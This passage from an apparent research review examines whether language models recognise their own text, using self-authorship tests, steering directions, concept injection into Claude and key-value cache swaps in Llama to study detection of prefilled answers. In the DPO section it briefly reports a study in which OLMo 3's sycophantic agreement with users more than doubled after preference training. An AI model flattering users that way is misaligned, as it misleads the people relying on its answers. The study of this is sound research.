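| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Standard DPO produced the ability but SFT on the preferred answers didn't, so training on those answers alone wasn't enough. Training needed a consistent contrast between better and worse answers. The subject of the pairs mattered little, since training on any one subject gave at least some ability. DPO applied directly to the base model also worked, with a difference of 8.4 points, so SFT wasn't necessary first.

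This result is compatible with the entropy experiment, where SFT was enough to produce a gap, because the two experiments measure different abilities. Macar and colleagues changed the network's internal states without changing the text, so a model could pass their test without being able to tell its own tokens from foreign ones. G. and Lindsey used an unmodified network and varied who wrote the text.

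The tests also differ in that the entropy gap can be measured without asking the model anything, while the injection test requires a correct verbal answer. A model that says yes too readily will fail the injection test even if its internal states contain the relevant information. Training can also suppress correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma 3 27B, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. SFT could therefore change how a model processes its own text without enabling it to report a change in its internal states.

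The shared role of DPO also doesn't show that the two abilities have a common cause, because DPO changes other behaviour too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. To test more directly whether the entropy gap depends on the same contrast as the detection of injected concepts, researchers could measure the gap in models trained with shuffled and reversed preferences.

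## Asking a model whether it wrote a text

The most direct test of explicit recognition is to show a model a finished text and ask whether the model wrote it. In most of these tests, the text is in a user's message, so the chat header doesn't indicate who wrote it and the model must judge by the words.

### Llama 3 before and after post-training

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) gave this test to a base model and its chat version. They collected four kinds of text, with at least 1,000 examples of each. Three kinds were summaries or short answers based on news and Wikipedia articles, and the fourth continued passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act.

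They asked the question in two ways. In paired presentation, the model sees its own text next to someone else's response to the same task and picks the one it wrote. In individual presentation, it sees one text and answers yes or no. They scored the individual test by comparing the probability of "Yes" after the model's own text with the probability after the other author's. A model that can't tell the texts apart would therefore score about 50 per cent even if it nearly always says yes, but the score doesn't show how often the model's yes-or-no answers are right.

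When shown texts in pairs, the chat model could tell its own from human ones in all four sets. It could also tell its own from other AI models' texts in every set where this was tested, except the continuations. But it was using length as a clue, since its texts were usually longer than the human ones. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same number of characters, the chat model lost most of its ability to tell its own texts from other AI models'. It could still tell its own texts from human ones, though usually less well.

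Both models responded to length. The base model usually erred by attributing the longer text to someone else, while the chat model identified the longer text as its own. Post-training may therefore have taught the chat model that its own writing tends to be long, so length may be more than a confound.

The individual test gave these scores against human text:

| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
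| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The 52.3 per cent is within the range of chance, and the other three chat scores are above it.

Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model probably learned its own style from its outputs during post-training. Llama 3's post-training did include such text, since developers fine-tuned it on the best answers from its latest chat versions. But the experiment compared only the first and last stages of training, and the result may have a simpler explanation. In the documents a base model learns from, people ask each other "did you write this?", so the base model has no reason to take "you" to mean itself. Post-training teaches a model how assistants write and that "you" means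 an assistant. A model that had learned both could tell assistants' texts from human ones without knowing anything specific about its own. This would also explain why the chat model had so much trouble telling its own texts from other AI models' texts once the lengths were equal.

The chat model also made almost no use of perplexity, which was a very good clue. Always choosing the more predictable text, the one with lower perplexity, would have picked the model's own continuation over the human one in 99 per cent of pairs. For the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the same rule would have been right 80 per cent of the time. Yet when the alternative was human text, the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's choices was between −0.04 and 0.06.

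### A direction that controls the answer

To find out what the model was using instead, Ackerman and Panickssery selected 290 pairs in which it had judged both texts correctly. For each layer, they subtracted the model's average internal state at the end of human texts from its average at the end of its own texts, which gave a direction.

Adding the direction at layer 16, halfway through the network, while the model answered made it claim nearly every text as its own, and subtracting the direction made it deny nearly every text, whoever had written them. Removing the direction altogether cut the share of texts the model claimed from about half to less than 30 per cent. Adding the direction didn't change the model's answers to an unrelated question about names, so the effect wasn't simply a tendency to agree.

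Adding the direction at the text's tokens, but not at the answer position, also made the model more likely to say it wrote that text. When the model was shown two texts, this could make it switch its answer to the other one. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, by contrast, strong entropy steering at the summary's tokens only ever made the model deny writing the summary. The self-recognition direction is therefore a better candidate than entropy for what the judgment depends on, at least in the smaller model.

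The texts furthest along the direction are cheerful, supportive and conversational, while those at the opposite end are unpleasant or technically complex. The direction seems to measure how much a text resembles the answers that post-training encourages.

The direction also helps explain why the base model failed. In both the base model and the chat model, internal states lie further along it for self-written text than for other text. But this difference correlated with the answers only in the chat model, and even there the correlations for the continuations were only about 0.1. Pretraining apparently produced much of the relevant distinction between styles, and post-training connected it to a claim of authorship.

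### What a larger model claims

G. reports much stronger recognition in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model judged about 30 of its own one-sentence news summaries and about 30 written by humans, and G. recorded the probability it gave to the answer "Me". This probability averaged between 0.85 and 0.88 for the model's own summaries at sampling temperatures up to 1. It was close to zero for the human summaries and for the famous texts the model had memorized. In the smaller set that G. used for steering, the model judged 90 per cent correctly before steering.

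These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the smaller Llama because the samples are small and the scoring is different. The summaries came from the CNN and Daily Mail collection, where the human-written ones are three or four short sentences or phrases. If G. used those unaltered, a model could have identified many of them from the format alone.

The model wrongly identified its base version's summaries as its own, about as confidently as it identified summaries it had written. G. suggests that the model recognizes these summaries as something it could have produced. It gave similar answers for a set that G. labels as off-policy text from instruction-tuned models, which seems to conflict with G.'s statement that Llama can tell its own writing from other language models'.

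The model also denied writing some text that it had sampled. The default Assistant later claimed the summaries with a probability of 0.89 when the model had written them as a librarian, but only 0.05 when it had written them as a pirate. So the model rejects some text that it sampled and accepts some that it didn't, depending on how closely the style resembles the Assistant's. G. likewise describes the task as really one of recognizing the Assistant.

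### The Assistant as the alternative author

An author can be identified by comparing how well two candidates predict a text. Suppose a model playing a character $e$ considers only two possibilities, that it wrote the text $x$ or that an alternative author $r$ did. If $q_e(x)$ and $q_r(x)$ are the probabilities that the two would give the whole text, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{me}\mid x)}{P(\text{other}\mid x)} = \ln q_e(x) - \ln q_r(x) + \ln\frac{P(\text{me})}{P(\text{other})}$$

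For distinctive characters, G. proposes a comparison in which $r$ is always the default Assistant, regardless of who wrote the text. G. speculates that this is because a prompt such as "You are a pirate" shifts the model's internal states away from the Assistant's, and the model could undo that shift to estimate what the Assistant would have written. It couldn't estimate what the real author would have written in a similar way, because the prompt doesn't supply that author's shift.

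This would produce mistakes like the one in this invented example. A dragon writes a 20-token summary, and a pirate reads it. The pirate's average surprisal is 2.0 nats per token, and the Assistant's would be 2.8. The pirate claims the text because its total surprisal is 16 nats lower than the Assistant's would be, although the dragon's would have been lower than both.

G. observed this mistake. The model playing a pirate claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. Comparing the reader with the actual writer would have led to rejecting the text in both cases, whereas a comparison with the Assistant can give different answers in the two directions.

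The evidence for the account is indirect because it uses the difference between the Assistant's entropy on a text and the character's, rather than the probabilities in the formula. Entropy and surprisal can diverge on text that neither the Assistant nor the character wrote. One rule used either the entropy difference or plain entropy, depending on how far a character was from the Assistant. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the judgments of characters left out of the fitting.

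The account also doesn't explain how Llama recognizes its own summaries when nobody has given it a character, though it may explain how Llama judges authorship while playing one, such as a dragon. If the Assistant is both the reader and the alternative author, $q_e$ and $q_r$ are the same and cancel, so every text would get the same answer. G. tried the base model as the alternative instead, but it did no better than many of the characters.

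### Better text, longer text

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested ten of the leading models of the time and found no consistent ability to recognize their own answers. Given several answers, the models tended to pick the one they considered best, regardless of which model had written it.

A model that picks the better text as its own will seem able to recognize its writing when the other author is weaker, and unable to when the other author is stronger. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. They measured each model's strength by its rating on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. When a user's message showed a model two texts, one of them its own, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points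 for every 100 rating points by which the model exceeded the other author. Models were almost always right against much weaker authors and did worse than chance against stronger ones. With pairs, asking which text was better gave very similar results to asking which was the model's own.

St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would recognize its own text against that of an equally rated author. When texts were shown in pairs, the estimate was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations. So the models recognize their own writing to some extent, beyond preferring good writing, though texts from equally rated models can still differ in length or correctness, which the study didn't control for.

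Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, showed models one text at a time instead of two. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, and all ten judged every text. When asked to choose the author from a list of the ten, they were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing. At least 94 per cent of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40 per cent of the texts.

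Naming the author also requires a model to identify its own name. In one case, GPT-5 dismissed its own name, reasoning that GPT-5 hadn't been released. A model could therefore recognize its own style and still name the wrong author.

Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a text, yes or no. Only 10 per cent of the texts were the model's own, so always answering no would be right 90 per cent of the time, and most models scored below that. This is weaker evidence against recognition than it seems, because a model can have some ability to recognise its own texts and still score below 90 per cent. For example, a model that says yes to 60 per cent of its own texts and 30 per cent of the others has an accuracy of only $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 69$ per cent.

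In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) avoided this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on other texts. The imaginary model would score 65 per cent, and any model that always gives the same answer would score 50. They asked GPT-5 and four smaller, faster or older models whether they had written solutions to Python problems from three benchmarks.

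Balanced accuracy was between 49 and 58 per cent in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The models differed mainly in how often they answered that they had written the code. GPT-5 answered yes for none of 1,668 solutions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast answered yes for 58 to 97 per cent. Grok had the best result, on a set of data-analysis problems, where it answered yes for 89 per cent of its own solutions and 72 per cent of the others.

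Barkhordar and Thapa found that models' seemingly much better results in paired tests were closely tied to code length. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own solution 83.9 per cent of the time against DeepSeek-V3, whose code was usually shorter, but only 31.5 per cent of the time against GPT-5, whose code was usually longer. Across 14 pairings, a model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one. When the researchers removed comments and type annotations and gave local variables neutral names, GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9 to 45.2 per cent.

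Code may be an unusually hard case, because a short program can be written in only a limited number of ways. Most of the models tested were also not their developers' strongest. Still, the results make it difficult to treat a high score in paired presentation as evidence of self-recognition without checking whether a simple rule, such as "choose the longer one", could explain it.

### Human or AI

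A model that always denies writing a text may still rate its own texts as slightly more likely to be its own, which a count of yes answers can't show. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports an example from a pilot study of German chat messages, some written by students and the rest by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had been told to sound natural. When asked whether each message was by a human or an AI, Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 14 per cent of its own messages AI. Yet its confidence ratings ranked an AI message as more likely to be AI-written than a human one in 69 to 90 per cent of comparisons, depending on the prompt. For GPT-5.4, the range was 53 to 73 per cent.

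Laubrock's main study compared six open base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. The texts were the chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, all in German. The models again had to say whether a human or an AI had written each text, not whether they had written it themselves. Other models had written the AI texts, so a model could answer perfectly without recognizing any of its own writing. But the question does test whether a model can connect the features of a text to an answer about its author, which it would also need to do to recognize its own text by style.

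The study measures sensitivity with $d'$ ("d-prime"), a measure from the psychology of perception that, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on how readily a model says "AI". It is the average "AI" score of AI texts minus that of human texts, in units of the scores' standard deviation. If $d'$ is 0, the model can't tell the two apart. If it is 1, a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text 76 per cent of the time. If it is negative, human texts score higher on average than AI texts.

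Probes trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper texts and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers were far worse, with an average $d'$ across the 18 combinations of model and text type of 0.09 for the base models and −0.25 after post-training. These averages correspond to ranking about 52 and 43 per cent of pairs correctly.

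The average fall of 0.34 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.11 to 0.56. $d'$ fell in 14 of the 18 combinations, and the average fall was 0.29 when Laubrock also used two other prompts. The change varied a lot between combinations. For Gemma 3 12B on the textbook summaries, $d'$ fell from 1.64 to 0.68, while for OLMo 2 on the chat messages it rose from −0.07 to 0.28.

In the models with published intermediate checkpoints, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. Apertus's $d'$ on the textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and stayed near zero through reinforcement learning and DPO. Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples neither caused nor reversed the loss. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and a sample of Apertus's, and found no requests to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text.

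Most of the post-trained models seem to have followed a stereotype, taking long words and many nouns as signs of AI writing. But the AI chat messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. No single set of cues would have worked for every kind of text. When Laubrock trained a probe on the newspaper texts and applied it to the chat messages, it usually ranked the students' messages as more AI-like than the AI's.

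These results may have the same cause as the Llama 3 result, although the two seem to contradict each other. In the Llama 3 experiment, post-training created an ability that the base model lacked. If post-training gives a model a fixed idea of how an AI writes, the model will answer accurately only when the text fits that idea. The Llama model judged English text in its own usual style, while most of the models in the German study judged text that other systems had written, some of it with instructions to imitate particular people. The two studies also used different questions, so one study's result doesn't necessarily apply to the other's setup.

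### What the states contain and what the model answers

Internal states can separate texts even better than Laubrock's probes suggest. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarize BBC articles in one or two sentences. They trained a linear classifier on each model's internal states to separate its summaries from the human ones. Even without the original prompt, the classifiers ranked the model's summary above the human one in 98.6 to 99.99 per cent of comparisons. When Ackerman and Panickssery asked a closely related Llama model about its summaries of BBC articles, it answered correctly in only 61 per cent of comparisons.

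This gap is real, but it doesn't mean that the model knows it wrote the text and fails to say so. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled summaries, while the model answered without any examples. The other author was always human, so the classifier may have learned to detect AI writing in general. Laubrock found that classifiers using only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes. A probe's success may therefore show only that the texts differ, and anything that stores the words would preserve that difference.

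In the same experiment, perplexity was almost as good as the classifier when the original prompt preceded the summary, ranking 97 to 99.7 per cent of comparisons correctly. Without the prompt, it ranked only 32 to 52 per cent correctly. The model sampled the summary after that prompt, so a text pasted into a new conversation without its prompt has lost some of the evidence that the model wrote it.

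*From Implicit to Explicit* also finds that a model's internal states can distinguish its own text from other text even when its answers about individual texts don't. The paper's remedy uses those states to classify a text, then edits them so that the model answers correctly. This shows that the states contain enough information to classify the text, but the added procedure does the classifying, so the model hasn't learned to use that information itself.

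A model can also tell two styles apart but attribute each to the wrong author. Barkhordar and Thapa gave GPT-5.3-Codex two solutions to each problem, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which model wrote which. It identified Claude's solution only 7.8 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so it must have been telling the solutions apart. It apparently associated Claude with documented code, which the smaller Claude Haiku writes, but Claude Opus rarely documented its solutions.

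A small amount of training can supply the missing connection. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or together with about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of German news texts. The table shows $d'$ for the resulting answers.

| Texts judged | Without the judgments | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts of the kind used in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
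| Newspaper texts | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

The correct labels improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but made them worse on chat messages. The model had learned the signs of AI writing in news and applied them to every kind of text, but the signs in chat are different.

St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to answer whether they had written a text, using small sets of texts labeled with the correct answers. Half the texts in each set were the model's own. Recognition generally improved even in formats and subjects that the training hadn't covered, though results on code were less consistent. They also trained GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, to identify a Qwen model's writing as its own, and this also carried over to other formats.

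Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to say "I wrote this", whether or not the statement is true. The model learns to link a style with a claim of authorship. Plain reinforcement learning on mathematics or code doesn't reward such a link, but it could still change the model's style and so make an existing link more or less accurate. No study of finished texts has isolated the effect of reinforcement learning on whether a model claims to have written them.

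### From a whole text to one token

Style is spread thinly over many tokens, so it is poor evidence about any one of them. The Llama 3 continuations were about 400 tokens long, and the chat model's answers separated them from human text in 65.8 per cent of comparisons. That corresponds to a $d'$ of 0.58. If every token contributed equally and independently, $d'$ would grow with the square root of the length, so a single token would have

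$$d'_1 = \frac{0.58}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.029$$

With that much evidence, a model comparing one of its own tokens with a foreign one would correctly identify its own 50.8 per cent of the time. For an inserted passage of 50 tokens, the figure would be about 56 per cent.

A single very improbable word can be strong evidence that a text was edited. That evidence comes from the token's probability in its context, which the Llama 3 chat model seemed not to use when it judged whole texts. A model might detect such a word even if it is very poor at recognizing its own style.

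An inserted token is also harder to recognize because it sits in the assistant's turn, where St. Amand and colleagues found recognition weakest. When they placed a single text in an earlier assistant turn and asked the model whether it had written the text, every model's estimated accuracy at telling its own text from an equally rated author's was within 5 percentage points of chance.

Some models judge whether they wrote a text by the role of the message it appears in. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same neutral descriptions in an assistant, user or system message and asked 25 open models who had written them. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the text was in the assistant's message and at most 0.07 when it was in either of the others, though it hadn't generated the text in any of the three cases. Seven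 of the 25 models showed this pattern. In 13, including those seven, the internal states distinguished text in the assistant's message from the same text in the other two roles.

Li and colleagues count it as success when a model claims whatever is in its own turn, since a deployed model normally relies on the conversation to know what it wrote, but the same behaviour is a mistake when a token has been inserted. When they edited a few directions in the internal states of six models so that text in the assistant's message resembled text in the user's, the claims almost disappeared, falling to 0.07 or below in every model. The header's influence can depend on small details of the chat format. Qwen's template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages, and without that block the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

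Li and colleagues suggest that this marking of the assistant's messages forms during reinforcement learning for agents, which have to distinguish their own records from everything else in the context. Qwen3.8-27B has the marking and two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture don't, so architecture alone can't explain it. But the three models may differ in many parts of their training, and nobody has compared checkpoints from before and after the agent training. Even if the suggestion is right, such training would have taught the model to rely on the header, which stays the same when someone edits the text of a message.

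A model that scores poorly on finished texts may still be able to notice an edit in an ongoing conversation, because it can draw on the internal states it computed before the inserted token, including any trace of what it was about to write. G. and Lindsey find that a model's reports about prefilled answers depend on these earlier states, which are missing when someone pastes a text into a new conversation.

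## How models compare an answer with what they meant to say

Before a model begins an answer, it has already predicted how the answer will start. In the assistant's turn, the next token normally comes from that prediction, so the prediction works rather like an intention. If someone inserts a different word, the model could later compare that word with its earlier prediction. Researchers tested whether models make this comparison in two sets of experiments. They changed the states a model had computed before its answer but left the visible text unchanged.

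### An unrelated word in Claude's answer

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes the first of these in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025. The experimenter shows Claude a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asks which word comes to mind. The experimenter then fills in Claude's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude models usually reply that it was an accident.

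A model could get this right without using any earlier prediction, by rereading the sentence, working out what it would have answered, and finding that "bread" was unlikely. To test whether Claude uses its earlier states, Lindsey altered them. He recorded Claude's internal states just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added the resulting vector, which represents bread, to Claude's states at the tokens of the sentence.

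Lindsey calls this injection retroactive, which puzzled some readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The network processes the whole conversation, including the inserted word, and the experimenter changes its states at the sentence's positions during that processing, not afterward. Every later token can then draw on the changed states.

Lindsey ran the test on 50 random sentence-word pairs under three conditions: no injection, injection of the prefilled word's vector, and injection of a different word's vector. Another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the prefilled word, and the apology rate is the share of replies that did. When the vector matched the prefilled word, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended. It also invented reasons why the word had come to mind. The effect was strongest slightly past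 the network's middle layer.

Injecting the same vector after the prefill, at the tokens of the user's second question, had no similar effect. So having the idea of bread active while Claude answers that question isn't enough to produce the effect. Lindsey also measured whether Claude could still copy out the sentence, to check that the injection hadn't overwritten it.

### Differences between Claude models

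The study covered nine released models, from Claude Haiku 3 to Claude Opus 4.1. The matching vector reduced apologies most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and to a lesser extent in many of the others.

The small reductions are weak evidence, because Lindsey reports the largest reduction for each model across all the layers and injection strengths he tried. If a model apologises for the word 80 per cent of the time and the injection has no effect, then with 50 trials at each of 50 settings, the lowest apology rate would still be about 13 percentage points below the true rate by chance. Lindsey partly allows for this by comparing each result with whichever control had the lower apology rate.

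It is also hard to say why the two Opus models differ from the others. They were the most capable models in the study, but Claude models also differ in many other ways, including pretraining and post-training. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which share a base model with the released versions but have post-training that discourages refusals. On the injected-thought test, which Macar and colleagues also gave to Gemma and OLMo, some helpful-only variants gave many false alarms, while the released models gave almost none. Post-training can therefore change how readily a model reports something unusual.

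The original version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports only the injected-thought test for base models. These models often reported an injected thought when there was none, and no model named injected concepts more often than it gave false alarms. The base versions of Gemma and OLMo also failed. These results don't show whether a base model could notice an inserted word.

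### Intention or plausibility

The result fits the idea that Claude compares the word with an earlier prediction. But the injection may also have changed what Claude took the sentence to be about. A commenter in the discussion of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that it made Claude less certain that the sentence had nothing to do with bread. "Bread" would then seem to Claude a reasonable reply, and Claude could accept it without checking what it had planned to say. The copying check doesn't rule this out, because a model can copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with the wrong things.

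To separate the two explanations, researchers could show Claude the same exchange as a conversation between a user and a different assistant, apply the same injection, and ask whether that assistant meant to say "bread". If the injection changed this answer as much as it changed Claude's answers about its own reply, Claude would be judging how well the word suits the sentence. If it changed only the answers about Claude's own reply, that would be better evidence that Claude compares the word with its own intention.

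Injections are also artificial, since nothing like them happens in training or ordinary use. Attempts to repeat Lindsey's work have focused on the injected-thought test, which Opus 4 and 4.1 passed in about 20 per cent of trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on large open models, which could detect something unusual even when they couldn't reliably name the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that such reports were narrow and depended on the wording of the prompt.

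Other attempts found less evidence of introspection. In *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, the model never met Lindsey's full criteria in 400 trials. An injection strong enough to make it name the concept also turned its text into nonsense. The experiment used only two concepts and a compressed copy of the network, either of which might explain the failure. *Introspection or entropy* compares how injections change models' answers about injected thoughts with how they change answers to unrelated factual questions. The average difference was close to zero, although some models showed large differences in one direction or the other.

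These results make it risky to assume that other models would behave like Claude. They cast less doubt on the prefill experiment, which compared the matching word's vector with another word's. If any disturbance of the network could change the answer, both vectors should have changed it. A model that noticed the disturbance would also have more reason to call the word an accident, but Claude became more likely to call it intended.

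### Choosing a topic before the first token

G. and Lindsey studied intentions in Llama-3.1-70B with eight questions that let the model choose the topic, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The other seven asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from the base model and 50 from the instruction-tuned version.

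For every question, the instruction-tuned model picked its most common topic more often than the base model picked its own, and it mentioned fewer topics overall. G. and Lindsey call the spread over topics semantic entropy. For example, a model that picks pizza 90 per cent of the time and five other foods 2 per cent each has a semantic entropy of 0.49 nats, while one that picks equally among 25 foods has 3.22 nats.

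They interpret the result as a commitment to one topic before the first token. The samples alone support a slightly weaker claim, that the topic is predictable by then. A chatbot playing twenty questions doesn't have to choose an object until it names one, and the model here could likewise leave the topic unchosen until it names it, even if it would name pizza nearly every time. Part of the base model's variety may also come from predicting text by different writers, since the same question could appear in a school exercise or a forum post.

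G. and Lindsey then tested what happens when an answer begins with another topic. They paired each open question with a specific question that had the same number of tokens, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They took a short prefill from the model's most likely answer to the specific question, in this case "Haggis is". They placed this prefill after each of the two questions, let the model continue ten times, and measured its output entropy from token 6 to token 300.

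The same network wrote "Haggis is" in both cases, so the style is always its own. But the words follow from its own distribution only after the question about haggis, and are off-policy after the open question. Comparing different assistants makes it harder to separate a text's style from whether it is on-policy.

The paper contradicts itself about the result. One sentence in the main text says the instruction-tuned model's entropy is higher after the specific question, where the prefill is on-policy. The graph's caption says it is higher after the open question, where the prefill is off-policy, for all eight topics. The abstract, section heading and discussion agree with the caption, so the sentence in the main text is almost certainly a mistake. If the prefill made no difference, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of all eight topics showing higher entropy after the open question.

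The base model showed the opposite pattern, with lower entropy after the open question. G. and Lindsey suggest that the prefill narrows an otherwise wide choice of topics. Their explanation also fits the direction given in the caption, but it can't be complete, because "Haggis is" narrows the topic after both questions.

An unexpected topic may raise the instruction-tuned model's entropy as other surprising tokens do. The form of the opening may also be surprising, because an assistant asked to think of a food would probably begin with something like "One food I find interesting is" rather than "Haggis is". Prefilling "Pizza is" for a model that usually picks pizza would show how much of the rise comes from the form of the opening.

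### The key-value cache

To test whether Llama uses an earlier plan when someone asks about a prefill, G. and Lindsey changed the stored results of its earlier computation. A transformer keeps these in its key-value cache. In each layer, the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for every token, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and takes an average of their values that gives more weight to closer matches:

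$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} w_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad w_{t,i}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $o_t$ is what the token at position $t$ retrieves, $w_{t,i}$ is the weight on position $i$, and $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. This operation is called attention, and each layer performs it many times in parallel.

A token's key and value don't depend on later tokens, so the software can compute them once and store them. The network therefore computes the keys and values for the user's question before the answer exists. If an experimenter replaces them, later tokens retrieve different information about the question, even though the text of the conversation is the same.

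### Swapping the stored question

In the main experiment, G. and Lindsey used a system prompt to tell Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the user's question, analyse its answer for signs of a prefill, and end with a verdict. G. and Lindsey then replaced the cache entries for the open question with those for the matching specific question. The two questions were the same length, so each entry had a counterpart.

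| Question and answer in the text | Verdict with the original entries | Verdict with the entries for "Describe haggis" |
|---|---|---|
| "Think of a food", answered freely with another food | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| "Think of a food", with an answer that starts "Haggis is" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

In the first row, the answer no longer matched the stored question, and the model wrongly reported a prefill. The swap caused this error for all eight topics from at least one starting point, but for only five when it began with the first token of the answer. The result for all eight is weaker evidence than it seems, because trying several starting points gives more chances of success.

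In the second row, the swap made the stored question match the prefilled topic. G. and Lindsey tested this version on the five topics where a short prefill reliably led to detection: food, sport, chemical element, art form and technology. Before the swap, the model's probability for the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards it was 0.16 for the chemical element and below 0.01 for the other four. The range before the swap overstates how well the model would detect prefills in general, because G. and Lindsey chose topics where detection already worked.

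The swap worked even when it began only after the answer was complete, as the model was starting its analysis. A late swap is a better test because an early one could also change what the model goes on to write. The late swap's success also shows that the model doesn't settle its verdict while processing the answer, and must retrieve something from the question again when it judges.

Llama's stated reasons may be misleading. In a transcript without any swap, it correctly reported that its answer about the colour blue had a prefilled opening, citing a first sentence that was a bit more poetic than its usual tone. The system prompt had instructed it to look for changes of style. But in the swap experiment the verdict changed while the style of the answer stayed the same, so style can't have decided those verdicts by itself.

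It is less certain that the stored states contain an intention. The entries for "Describe haggis" hold the question itself as well as any plan for answering it. Any reader could see that an answer about haggis fits that question and one about pizza doesn't, so the model could have reached both of the changed verdicts by comparing the answer with the stored question.

The verdict before the swap is harder to explain that way. Haggis is a valid reply to "Think of a food", so a reader who didn't know what Llama would choose would have little reason to suspect a prefill, apart from the abrupt opening. To isolate the plan, researchers could change it without changing the meaning of the prompt. They could run the model on "Think of a food" twice, steer it towards haggis in one run, and swap the cache entries between the two runs. Lindsey's injection into Claude comes closer to this, because it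 adds a single concept and leaves the original sentence unchanged. It may still change what the sentence seems to be about.

### A separate route from surprise

If the verdict relied on the same signal that raises entropy after a surprising token, explicit and implicit recognition would share a mechanism. G. and Lindsey tested this by splitting the effect of the swap into two parts. In each layer they computed what attention retrieved with the original entries and with the replacements, and took the difference $\Delta$. They then separated it as

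$$\Delta = P\Delta + (I-P)\Delta$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged and $P$ keeps only the part that lies in the directions they had found for entropy and surprise. Adding $P\Delta$ alone left the verdict as it was before the swap. Adding only the rest, $(I-P)\Delta$, had the full effect. They conclude that the comparison doesn't go through the representations of entropy and surprise that they had identified.

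The first half of this result would be more convincing with a control. If those directions make up a small part of the network's internal space, most changes will lie largely outside them, and a random set of directions of the same size might also fail to change the verdict. The timing of the swap is better evidence for a separate route. The network had already computed how surprising each token of the answer was before the late swap, and those results stayed in place while the verdict changed.

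The verdict may still depend on probability. When the model starts its analysis, it may recompute how likely the answer was, given what it retrieves from the question, and represent the result in different directions. Lindsey suggests a similar mechanism for Claude, in which certain attention components compare the word in the answer (through the query) with the earlier prediction (through the key). In Claude too, different reports seem to use different parts of the network. The layer that worked best for the injected-thought test, about two-thirds of the way through the network, had no useful effect on the prefill test.

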